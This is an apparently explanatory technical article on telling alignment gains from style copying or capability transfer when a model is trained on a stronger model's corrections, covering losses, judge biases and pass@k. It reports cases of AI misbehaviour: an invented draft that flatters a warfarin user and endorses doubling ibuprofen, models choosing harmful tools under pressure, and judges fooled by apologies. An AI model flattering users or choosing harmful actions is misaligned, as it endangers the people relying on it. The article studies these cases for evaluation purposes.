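# Telling alignment gains from capability distillation in training on a stronger model's corrections

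## What correction data are and why their effects are ambiguous

Developers often improve a language model by training it on corrected versions of its own answers, and they often have a stronger model write the corrections. The trained model may then score better on alignment tests, which measure how far a model behaves as its developers intend, but the reason for the improvement is hard to establish. The model may have come to act on better values. It may also have picked up the stronger model's writing style, or learned facts and skills that the tests happen to reward.

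The *prompt* is the question or request given to the model. The *student* is the model in training, and its original answer to the prompt is the *draft*. The *teacher* is the model that writes the training text, and a *correction* is a rewritten version of a draft, used as the student's training target. The teacher is usually the stronger model, but in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model revise its own drafts.

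### How one training example comes about

The developer chooses a prompt and has the student answer it. The teacher then receives the prompt, the student's draft, an instruction about what to repair and sometimes a reference answer, and returns a correction. After a quality check, the developer saves the prompt and the correction as one training example.

*Beyond Imitation* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes these steps in unusual detail. The student was Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and the teacher was ChatGPT. A reward model (a separate model that scores how well an answer suits human preferences) rated each draft and a reference answer to the same prompt. The researchers kept only prompts where the draft scored badly and the reference scored much better. ChatGPT then classified the draft's fault as missing detail, inaccuracy, poor structure, or a final category that combined off-topic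 and harmful content. It corrected each kind of fault using a different prompt, and every prompt told it to change as little as possible. This produced 17,333 examples. On average, a correction was about 39 word-level edits from the draft, compared with 76 for the reference answer, and the reward score rose from −1.07 for drafts to 1.78 for corrections.

Only one of those four faults involves values, and only in part. The rest concern knowledge, thoroughness and presentation, but all four are in one dataset meant for alignment.

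A narrower instruction to the teacher reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) asked a teacher to rewrite bad medical advice to be accurate and safe while keeping its tone and format, staying within 25% of its original length, and still giving real advice instead of a referral. (The bad advice came from an existing dataset, not from the student.) These limits keep style roughly constant, but the instruction still combines accuracy, which requires medical knowledge, with safety, which depends at least partly on the values the answer reflects.

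### What the training objective rewards

Supervised fine-tuning is further training that makes given target texts more probable. For a prompt *x* and a correction *c* of *N* tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(c_t \mid x, c_{<t})$$

Here θ denotes the student's adjustable parameters, and each term is computed from the probability that the student assigns to the next token of the correction, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The terms add up to the negative log-probability of the whole correction given the prompt, divided by the correction's length. The formula does not include the draft, which is used only to produce the correction. The student trains on the words that the teacher left unchanged as well as on those it changed.

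Every token carries the same weight, 1/*N*, whether it belongs to a new dosage, a new turn of phrase or a new moral judgement. *VCORE* (2025) points out that this assumes each token is equally informative and equally reliable. Tokens still affect the student differently, but the effect depends on how unexpected a token is, not how important, so an unfamiliar polite phrase can have as much effect as an unfamiliar fact. A token to which the student already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one at 0.01 adds about 4.6.

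The imbalance can be large. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) examines a dataset of legal questions in which citation strings took up 81% of the loss weight and the answers themselves 5%. Giving answers, citations and connecting prose equal shares helped the student learn the answers better. One 9-billion-parameter model improved from 0.65 to 0.76 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. At matched task accuracy, the weighting also changed how far fine-tuning eroded the model's safety guardrails, so training on the same text can produce students that are equally skilled but behave differently.

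The formula also has no term for where the target came from. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) makes the general point that the same supervised fine-tuning loss can stabilise something the model already does or teach it something it would never have produced.

Some later experiments use the draft a second time. A *preference pair* consists of two answers to one prompt with a label for the better one, and correction data supply such pairs almost for free, with the correction *c* preferred to the draft *d*. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, whose main project was a separate small model that does the correcting, fed pairs of this kind back into the training of the original model. One common way to train on them is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference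 Optimization*, introduced. For one pair its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(c\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(d\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(d\mid x)}\right)$$

where *p*<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the student from before this training, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and β sets how strongly the method holds the student to that copy. Training raises the probability of the correction relative to the draft, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the student still ranks the wrong way round. Any wording that the two answers share before the first edit cancels out. DPO thus concentrates on the difference between draft and correction better than supervised fine-tuning does, but if that difference mixes a fact with a courtesy, DPO still rewards the mixture.

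### One correction with three edits

In an invented case, a man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, writes that his knee hurts and he plans to double his ibuprofen, and that he hopes this is fine. The student's draft reads: "Smart plan. Ibuprofen does not interact with warfarin. Double the dose and stop worrying." The teacher's correction reads: "Ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take warfarin. It would be safer not to double the dose, and a pharmacist can suggest another painkiller."

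The teacher has fixed a medical error, turned a brusque order into a suggestion and removed a flattering compliment. It is unclear what the student learns from these corrections. Perhaps it is learning about the interaction for the first time. Perhaps it had already learned the fact but produced it only on some attempts. Or perhaps it made the false statement because the man hoped to hear it, in which case the error and the flattery were the same fault. The effect of removing the compliment is also unclear. The student may learn to contradict people when their plans are dangerous, or it may learn only to leave out compliments and still endorse the next bad plan.

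Suppose a developer trains the student on ten thousand such corrections and then tests it on medical advice. A judge model, a language model that grades other models' answers, gives it higher marks than before. The marks reflect accuracy, tone and candour together.

### Four explanations for a higher score

Separating the explanations requires distinguishing capability from propensity. A capability is what a model is able to do, while a propensity is what it tends to do when it could act in several ways. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) describes this as the difference between what a model can do and what it would do.

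Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. They write the chance that a model with capability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty *b* as σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where *a* sets how sharply success sets in. More capability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

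with *A* as a scaling factor, so that success is likely only when the tendency θ lies between a lower limit *b<sub>l</sub>* and an upper limit *b<sub>u</sub>*. Readiness to agree with the user is a case in point. A student with too much of it approves the double dose, and a student with too little disputes plans that are perfectly sound. An alignment gain is therefore a movement towards the right band, and "more" of a trait is no measure of it.

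In these terms, a higher score after training on corrections has four possible explanations, any or all of which may contribute.

| Explanation | What changed in the student | What observation would count for it |
|---|---|---|
| Style gain | Tone, length or format, with no change in substance | The rise disappears when graders compare answers of similar tone and length, or score only the substance |
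| Imported capability | Knowledge or skill that the student lacked and learned from the teacher's text | Before training the student fails across many attempts and phrasings, even on a plain exam question; afterwards it succeeds |
| Elicited capability | More reliable use of a skill that the student already had | Before training the student succeeds on some attempts or with a hint; afterwards it succeeds on most, whatever the user hopes to hear |
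| Alignment gain | Propensity, in the direction of the intended values | Where the student could already give either answer, it now chooses the intended one more often, including in situations unlike the training data |

Whether a capability counts as imported or elicited depends on how much effort it takes to draw it out of the model. Li and Liu note that a language model gives some tiny probability to a vast number of texts, so the mere possibility of an output doesn't show that the model has a capability. They ask instead what a model can produce within a practical number of attempts. Ordinary scores don't reliably separate elicitation from teaching. According to Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, both can improve accuracy and loss, and both can start from the same score, because a hidden capability may look just like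 a missing one.

Elicited capability is even easier to confuse with alignment gain, because in both cases the student already had the knowledge. In the warfarin case, one way to distinguish them is to ask about the interaction once neutrally and once as a user who plainly wants a yes. Suppose the student at first answers correctly 95% of the time in the neutral version and 40% when the user wants a yes, and training raises the second figure to 90%. Training has then changed how the student responds to the user's wishes, which is a propensity. If both figures had risen from 40% to 90%, better recall would be the simpler explanation. Even the first pattern shows a change only for this kind of question, since a student can acquire a narrow habit about drug interactions without becoming more candid in general. A change in propensity may also be unwanted, because a teacher's text can pass on tendencies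 that nobody meant to teach.

Published results show that a single score is not enough to identify an alignment gain. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, the ordinary supervised fine-tuning baseline raised Alpaca-7B's reward score from 3.96 to 4.56. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, barely changed (39.2 before, 39.3 after), and its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 33.7 to 22.0. Together, the three results look more like a change in style, or a narrow fit to the reward model, than the better alignment that the reward score alone suggests. The researchers also picked the training checkpoint with the highest reward score on the test set, which supports this reading.

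Imported medical knowledge is an unlikely explanation for Epifano's results. The student there trained on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, which also makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Replacing a quarter of the bad advice with corrections cut the share of misaligned answers from 28.5% to 19.5% and raised the judged quality of answers to new medical questions by 17.3 points out of 100. But scores on the medical exam MedQA stayed within about a third of a percentage point of the original model's in every version tested, with or without corrections, and the original model had answered medical questions well before it was trained on bad advice. Style probably does not explain much of the improvement either, since the teacher kept the corrections close to the originals in tone and length. The remaining explanations are elicited capability and alignment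 gain, and these measurements do not distinguish between them. The experiment also tested corrections as partial protection against harmful training data, and their effects may differ when they are used to improve a sound student.

### Why it matters which explanation is right

A student can learn a great deal from its teacher and still behave as before when its goals conflict. Sehwag and colleagues tested how models behave under such conflicts. They gave each model a task and two simulated tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful, and explicitly warned it against using the harmful one. The safe tool then returned errors while the model came under increasing pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Because either tool could complete the task, the choice reflected propensity rather than skill. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, chose the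 harmful tool in 79.0% of cases. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent name but left its description and the warning unchanged. Across the models, general capability was only weakly related to the propensity to choose the harmful tool. The study compared finished models in simulated settings, so it cannot show how correction training would change any one of them, but it gives no reason to expect that a more knowledgeable student will also make safer choices.

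Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe risk as the joint product of sufficient capability and certain propensities, so corrections that raise a student's capability without changing its propensities can make it more dangerous. A student that still aims to please, but now knows more pharmacology, can give the man with the sore knee a more convincing reason to double his dose. If the student acts through tools, added skill lets it do more when it chooses badly. A developer who mistakes imported capability for an alignment gain is also likely to trust the model with more.

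## Checking whether the gain is only style

Style is the first explanation to rule out, because student models pick it up quickly and both human raters and judge models reward it. In the classic demonstration, from 2023, people who compared the results mistook a change in style for a gain in ability. The student models in that study trained on ChatGPT's own answers instead of corrections, but the training objective was the same.

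### Students that sounded like ChatGPT

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its output and reported that these models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such reports in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT text, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which answer. The workers judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

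The improvement disappeared on tests with fixed answers. Accuracy on MMLU, Natural Questions (short factual questions on topics Wikipedia covers) and HumanEval (small programming tasks) stayed flat or fell as the amount of ChatGPT text grew. But the answers became more like ChatGPT's in style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% after fine-tuning on the most ChatGPT text, close to the 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, one student model followed ChatGPT's structure of an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but its content was completely wrong.

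Crowd workers had little chance of catching such errors. The researchers had already removed coding questions because raters couldn't review them reliably, and a rater without expertise can judge by little besides fluency and confidence. But GPT-4's grades showed the same trends, so using a more knowledgeable grader was not enough to fix the problem.

Narrow imitation worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 brief question-and-answer pairs resembling Natural Questions. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter student's score on that benchmark from 20 to 27, close to ChatGPT's 31, while training on the broad conversational data lowered it to 15. The smaller LLaMA rose from 17 to 22 with the narrow data and fell to 10 with the broad data. This difference may be partly due to format, because Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match with the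 reference answer. A student that answers conversationally can give the right answer and still be marked wrong, so its style can hide a capability.

Ten thousand corrections on medical questions are closer to the narrow dataset than to the broad one, so the student could plausibly have gained knowledge from them. The 2023 pessimism about broad imitation is also outdated, since later work such as *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student can learn to reason better from a teacher's worked solutions.

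Gudibande and colleagues also report a result that bears more directly on alignment. As the amount of ChatGPT text grew, the students produced less toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw out offensive language, because they learned to decline as ChatGPT does. The researchers describe this as inheriting the teacher's safety and toxicity "style", which understates the change, since a student that declines an abusive request has changed what it does as well as how it sounds. But the measure was an automatic toxicity score, and a student can learn when ChatGPT apologises without learning anything that would guide it in other situations. Students evidently pick up refusal habits along with formatting such as bullet points, even when they gain no knowledge. A better safety score alongside flat exam results could therefore reflect a real change in propensity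 or a copied formula.

### What raters and judge models reward

Length is the easiest feature to exploit. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that one model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to give as much detail as possible. Newer judges also favour longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank one another's answers to 620 questions from practising physicians. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight.

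Judges may not favor length by itself, however. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) reports that win rates in safety comparisons moved by less than 2.5 points when a model reworded answers at greater length without changing their meaning. Longer answers probably win largely because they contain more material, whether or not it is correct. This makes corrections harder to test, because a teacher often lengthens a draft by adding the kind of warning or explanation that a judge will credit.

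Human voters care about formatting too, though less than about length. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) analyzed these votes and estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. Arena's *Sentiment Control* found that tone also has an effect, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time. In the warfarin case, the flattering draft is cheerful and the correction is not, so style could count against a sound correction in human votes.

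In safety tests, the most misleading style feature is an apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apologetic sentence to the start of answers to risky prompts and left the rest unchanged. In one example, an apology and a statement of refusal are followed by the requested conspiracy tweets in full. When asked which version was safer, GPT-4 Turbo favoured the one with the apology by a net 97 percentage points, although the two were equally harmful. The effect shrank to about 15 points when the judge compared answers from two different models, as is more usual, but a 15-point gain would still look like a respectable alignment result. Judges that agreed with human graders more often were not reliably harder to fool.

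In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered a strong model's answers in several ways and measured how much each change lowered its judged score. A sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96% and extreme concision by 63%, but changing one important fact in every answer lowered it by only 13%. The changes aren't equal in extent, because sarcasm affects every sentence and the false fact only one. Still, few developers would choose those penalties. The researchers also found that adding DPO to one fine-tuned model raised its judged score from 18.0 to 40.8, while its average on world-knowledge tests fell from 23.6 to 21.8 and its average on safety tests rose from 43.9 to 48.9. Safety did improve somewhat, but nobody could have inferred by how much from the judged score. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) restyled research ideas under controlled conditions and found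 that four general-purpose judges were still sensitive to presentation and weak at distinguishing substance.

### When the judge is related to the teacher

A student trained on GPT-4o's answers writes somewhat like GPT-4o, and a GPT-4o judge tends to rate that style higher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, trained separate copies of a student on each set of answers, and had the three teachers judge the students against one another. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers in the comparison. For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. At that score, a student with an average win rate of 50% would win roughly 62% of the comparisons judged by its own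 teacher and 38% of those judged by the other.

The bias was close to zero between GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, so a judge related to the teacher does not always favor its students. Where the bias did appear, it was smaller when the relation was more distant. It was 8.9% when the judge was another model from the teacher's series and 2.8% when the judge came from an older series by the same company. Using a judge from a different company does not guarantee that the bias disappears. When the training text came from a model that had learned from the judge's output, the score was still between 19% and 22%, and developers rarely disclose whose output their models have learned from. The bias was also larger for subjective questions and criteria than for mathematics, which is a problem for alignment tests because most of their criteria are subjective.

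Li and colleagues also report a leakage score of only 5.2% for DPO, but this doesn't show that DPO on correction pairs is safe. In their experiment, the teacher only chose between two answers written by other models, so the student never trained on the teacher's prose. In a correction pair, the teacher writes the preferred answer.

Hiding the models' names does not stop judges from favouring their own answers or their own students. In Li and colleagues' study, judges favoured their own students even though they could not reliably recognise them. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, judges who could not see the names placed their own answers 1.22 ranks higher than outside judges did. Revealing the names made the bias slightly smaller, and giving the judges a grading rubric made little difference.

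How strongly a judge favours models from its own family has to be measured. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral judges. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did find it in Llama judges, as well as in Qwen, Gemma and Yi judges, at 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The paper also shows that the bias is easy to mismeasure. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families mixes bias with quality, since a strong family deserves more support. The sound comparison holds the answers fixed and changes the judge.

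That method applies directly to correction training. Several judges compare the same answers from before and after training, and the developer compares the gains measured by each judge. If the teacher's sibling prefers the trained student in 70% of cases and three unrelated judges prefer it in about 58%, the 12-point difference is suspect. Pairwise choices are better for this than scores. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than outside judges did but still ranked them more than two places higher.

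### Taking style out of the score

The standard adjustment is a regression. For a comparison between answers A and B with lengths ℓ<sub>A</sub> and ℓ<sub>B</sub>, LMSYS models the chance that A wins as

$$P(\text{A wins})=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z\big),\qquad z=\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B}$$

where β<sub>A</sub> and β<sub>B</sub> are the strengths of the two models, σ is the logistic function as before, and γ is the weight of the length difference *z*, which LMSYS also rescales. Setting *z* to zero estimates the result at equal length. Lists, headers and bold type enter as further terms of the same form. The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place on Chatbot Arena, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Dubois and colleagues apply a similar correction to a judge model's verdicts, which narrowed the swing from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6% and brought AlpacaEval's ranking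 of models closer to that of human voters. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) extends the judge-model version to formatting, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a 2025 leaderboard that corrects human votes for loading time as well.

The regression has two weaknesses in a before-and-after comparison. First, if the trained student always writes longer answers, the data contain no comparisons at equal length and the estimate is an extrapolation. Asking both versions of the student for concise, ordinary and detailed answers would make their lengths overlap. Second, length can be a consequence of quality. A correct warning about bleeding makes an answer longer, and the regression may remove some of the credit for it. LMSYS acknowledges this limit, since its analysis does not vary the length of answers at random.

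A more direct way to blind the judge is to have an unrelated model rewrite both answers in one plain style and show the judge only the rewritten versions. Li and colleagues tried this one feature at a time. For GPT-4o and Gemini students, removing style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. For LLaMA and Gemini students, the same steps cut it only from 18.8% to between 14% and 15%. In a separate test against human labels, simple paraphrasing did not reduce the judge's bias. Rewriting is worth doing, but it does not remove the need for an unrelated judge.

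Any judge should be shown each pair in both orders, because the judges tested by Awuni and colleagues changed their verdict with the order in 55.4% of cases. Random error alone cannot explain that rate, since a judge that independently picks a given answer with probability *p* each time will contradict itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. A panel of judges from several model families is better than a single judge, provided that the teacher's family does not dominate it. However, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that even their best panels remained sensitive to superficial features.

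Facts need a separate check from the judge's overall verdict. For the warfarin question, a grader with a reference answer can record whether the student states that the drugs interact and whether it advises against doubling the dose. Style is unlikely to affect either result much. Recording them separately also matters because a student can state the interaction correctly and still approve the doubled dose, which an overall mark would hide.

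### Training on restyled drafts

All of these adjustments work on the scores. To find out how much a student gains from the teacher's style alone, the developer has to train one on it. The teacher rewrites each draft in the manner of its corrections without changing what the draft claims or recommends, and a fresh copy of the student trains on the results. In the warfarin case the restyled draft might read: "Ibuprofen does not interact with warfarin. It would be reasonable to double the dose, and there is no need for concern." The measured tone is now the teacher's, but the false claim and the approval of the plan are still the student's. (Since this is dangerous advice in a reassuring voice, the resulting model should never leave the laboratory.)

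The comparison becomes clearer with two further runs.

| Training text | Substance | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched drafts | Student's | Student's |
| Restyled drafts | Student's | Teacher's |
| Corrections in the student's voice | Teacher's | Student's |
| Corrections | Teacher's | Teacher's |

The score after training on restyled drafts minus the score after training on untouched drafts estimates what style contributes. The untrained student is the wrong baseline because developers often select prompts on which the draft was poor, as Guo and colleagues did, and training a student on its own worst answers may lower its score whatever their style. Training on corrections in the student's voice provides a cross-check, since any gain over untouched drafts must then come from substance. If the two gains do not add up to the full gain from corrections, style and substance are interacting.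 For example, a judge might give credit for a warning only when its tone is calm.

Both kinds of rewriting have precedents. Feuer and colleagues told their rewriting model not to change or remove any factual claim. To produce training data, *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) had a Qwen model rewrite Gemini's reasoning in Qwen's voice while keeping the chain of facts and the final answer the same. Another model followed those instructions badly and needed them worded differently. A strong teacher may well correct an error when asked only to polish the prose, so someone should compare the claims before and after rewriting and discard pairs whose claims differ.

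The compliment "Smart plan" is harder to classify, because approval is partly tone and partly substance. If the test measures flattery, approval counts as substance and the restyled draft must keep it, as the example above does in less enthusiastic words. The developer should decide how to classify such cases before seeing any scores. Where a correction is longer than the draft, the restyled draft should match the correction's length by elaborating on what the draft already said.

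Everything else about the runs should be identical, including the prompts, the number of examples and the training settings. One run of each is too few, because the result can depend on the random seed. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) used control runs of this kind, varying only the target text. On a measure that the style training did not target, the shift was 1.34 percentage points with one seed, clearly different from zero, but 0.46 and 0.65 points with two others, neither clearly different from zero.

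If restyled drafts reproduce most of the gain, the alignment test is rewarding style, and its score cannot support a claim about values. The corrections may still have changed the student's propensities in ways that this test misses, just as students picked up ChatGPT's refusals without improving on exams. If restyled drafts reproduce little of the gain and unrelated judges still see it, something of substance has changed, though not necessarily a value. The student trained on 6,000 trivia questions would easily pass this check, and so would one that had learned a single fact about ibuprofen and was still as eager to please as before.

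## Checking whether capability was gained, drawn out or lost

A gain that remains after the style checks may still come from capability that the student learned from the stronger model, or that it already had and training drew out. Training on another model's text can also make a student worse at tasks it could do before. To check for these effects, a developer needs questions with known answers and an estimate of what the student could do before training.

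### The superficial alignment hypothesis

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023) describes a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 curated examples and proposes the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, a model gains its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pre-training, the initial training on a vast body of text, and later training mainly teaches it which format to answer in. If this were strictly true, a stronger model's corrections could add very little knowledge or capability, and any rise in the student's exam scores would come from style or from capabilities it already had that training drew out.

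In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the claim by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples. GPT-4o then sorted the models' wrong answers by type of error. On grade-school mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training sets of 7,500 and 2,700 examples, respectively.

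In another comparison, one student trained on 1,000 examples of LIMA's general chat data and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The chat-trained student solved 14.7% of the mathematics problems and the maths-trained student solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the chat-trained student's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained student's 0.24% of the time. Capability therefore has to be measured against an answer key.

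If a student reasons better after training on more examples, that doesn't prove the examples supplied the ability. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama-3's training data ended. Training the model on multi-step questions that contained no information about those events still raised its accuracy on direct questions about them from 8% to 32%. The student may have become better at guessing or recalling stray facts, but the training data can't have taught it the answers.

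A later version of the hypothesis avoids the vague words "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how much information someone must add to a model before it performs a task well. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

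where *P* is a program that may use the model, and its length includes any training data it carries. The hypothesis then says that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pre-trained model is available. For some of the tasks they tried, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Other strong results were within reach of the pre-trained model only through programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training shortened those by several orders of magnitude. On this view the 2024 results and the hypothesis are compatible. It also means that the size of a correction dataset settles little. Ten thousand corrections as short as the one about warfarin come to more than 1.5 megabytes of raw text, which is plenty for drawing out old skills and for adding new facts as well.

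Style and capability are also harder to separate than the hypothesis suggests. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained only the last layer of the untuned LLaMA-2 to imitate the official chat version. That layer converts the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. The altered model reproduced all of the chat version's improvement on tests of safety and toxicity, and on average 58% of its improvement in mathematics and 78% in truthfulness. They call the reproduced part superficial, but a student that solves more problems has gained something useful. In one example, the altered model opened with "To find the total cost", as the chat version did, and worked through the items one by one, but it got the final sum wrong and the chat version did not. Changing the opening words can evidently draw out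 some capability, though not all of it.

### Students that learned to reason

The early debate was about short answers. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a *reasoning model*, which writes out long working before it answers. It also released smaller models fine-tuned on about 800,000 of R1's responses, so they learned from R1's working as well as its final answers.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on only 17,000 solutions from R1. Its score rose from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and from 48.9% to 57.0% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 44.6% and 59.1% on the same tests. The students in the earlier *False Promise* study had copied ChatGPT's style without doing better on exams. After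 these results, a developer can no longer assume that imitation transfers only style. But the 40-point gain on AIME doesn't show whether the student acquired a new ability or began using one it already had.

### Pass@k

One way to investigate is to let the student try the same question many times. If it succeeds on a single attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

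$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose an untrained student mentions the bleeding risk in only 2% of its answers about ibuprofen and warfarin. Its pass@1 is then 2%, its pass@64 is 1 − 0.98<sup>64</sup>, or about 73%, and its pass@256 is over 99%. A second student that never mentions the risk stays at zero for any number of attempts. A test with one attempt per question would barely distinguish the two. If training raises both to 90% on a single attempt, it has probably elicited the fact from the first student and taught it to the second.

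An exam's pass@*k* is the average over its questions, and it can move in the opposite direction from accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three questions. One model has success rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003, and another has 0.5 on all three. The first is more accurate, at 60% against 50%, but its pass@256 is 84.5%, while the second's is almost 100%. So training can make a student more reliable on easy questions but less able to solve hard ones.

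No finite number of attempts proves that an ability is absent. If none of 256 attempts succeeds, the success rate is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. This limit is reasonable in practice and in line with the test Li and Liu propose, but it is still the developer's choice.

The method also fails when answers are easy to guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that picks at random has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. A yes-or-no question such as "Does ibuprofen interact with warfarin?" is even easier to guess. An open question about what the combination does to the body is better, and the grader should require the mechanism or the specific risk. The developer must also use the same prompt format and sampling temperature (the setting that controls how much answers vary) before and after training. A student that has become more repetitive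 will score lower on pass@*k* even if it has forgotten nothing.

### A teacher's knowledge and its reasoning patterns

Kim and colleagues used pass@*k* to separate the knowledge in a teacher's solutions from the teacher's way of reasoning. They compared three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. The first was the model as released. The second was DeepSeek's version, trained on the 800,000 R1 responses, which very probably contained mathematics the student had not known.

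They trained the third themselves, aiming to pass on only reasoning patterns. The student first attempted each of 7,500 training problems 256 times, and the researchers discarded any it never solved. A stronger model, QwQ-32B, then wrote solutions to the remaining problems, and the student trained on up to four correct solutions to each. Its accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 60% to 68%.

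On AIME 2025, the original model had a pass@256 of 56.7%, and doubling the number of attempts to 512 did not raise it. DeepSeek's version reached 70.0%. The version trained only on solvable problems beat the original when few attempts were allowed, but the original eventually overtook it as the number of attempts grew. That version also never solved 7 of 18 hard problems that the original had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, while DeepSeek's version never solved 2 of them.

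Kim and colleagues conclude that learning from a teacher expands capability only when the teacher's text brings new knowledge. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that new knowledge may explain the advantage of DeepSeek's version, which also had a different teacher and at least 25 times as much data. The gap between 56.7% and 70.0% on AIME 2025 is four problems out of 30. It is also hard to separate knowledge from a way of reasoning in a mathematics solution.

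Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, used artificial facts to remove that last difficulty. Each fact was a table of random digits, so a student could not work out an entry it had not learned. The skill was to combine table entries in a branching calculation, which required holding one result while computing another. The starting students had learned 20 tables and could do straight-line calculations, but almost always failed at branching ones. One teacher then learned five more tables, and another learned to branch using only the old tables.

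Students of the second teacher solved 79.1% of branching problems whose structure they had never seen, compared with 0.7% for a control group. With 32 attempts, the students solved 88.1%. A student can therefore gain a new skill without learning new facts, so "only new knowledge" is too strong a claim.

These students learned by *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. In the standard version of this method the new facts hardly came across. Students of the teacher with the extra tables answered just 13.1% of questions about them. The cause was the loss. For a student's probabilities *S* and a teacher's probabilities *T* over the next token *w*, the two common choices are

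$$\text{reverse: }\sum_w S(w)\log\frac{S(w)}{T(w)}\qquad\text{forward: }\sum_w T(w)\log\frac{T(w)}{S(w)}$$

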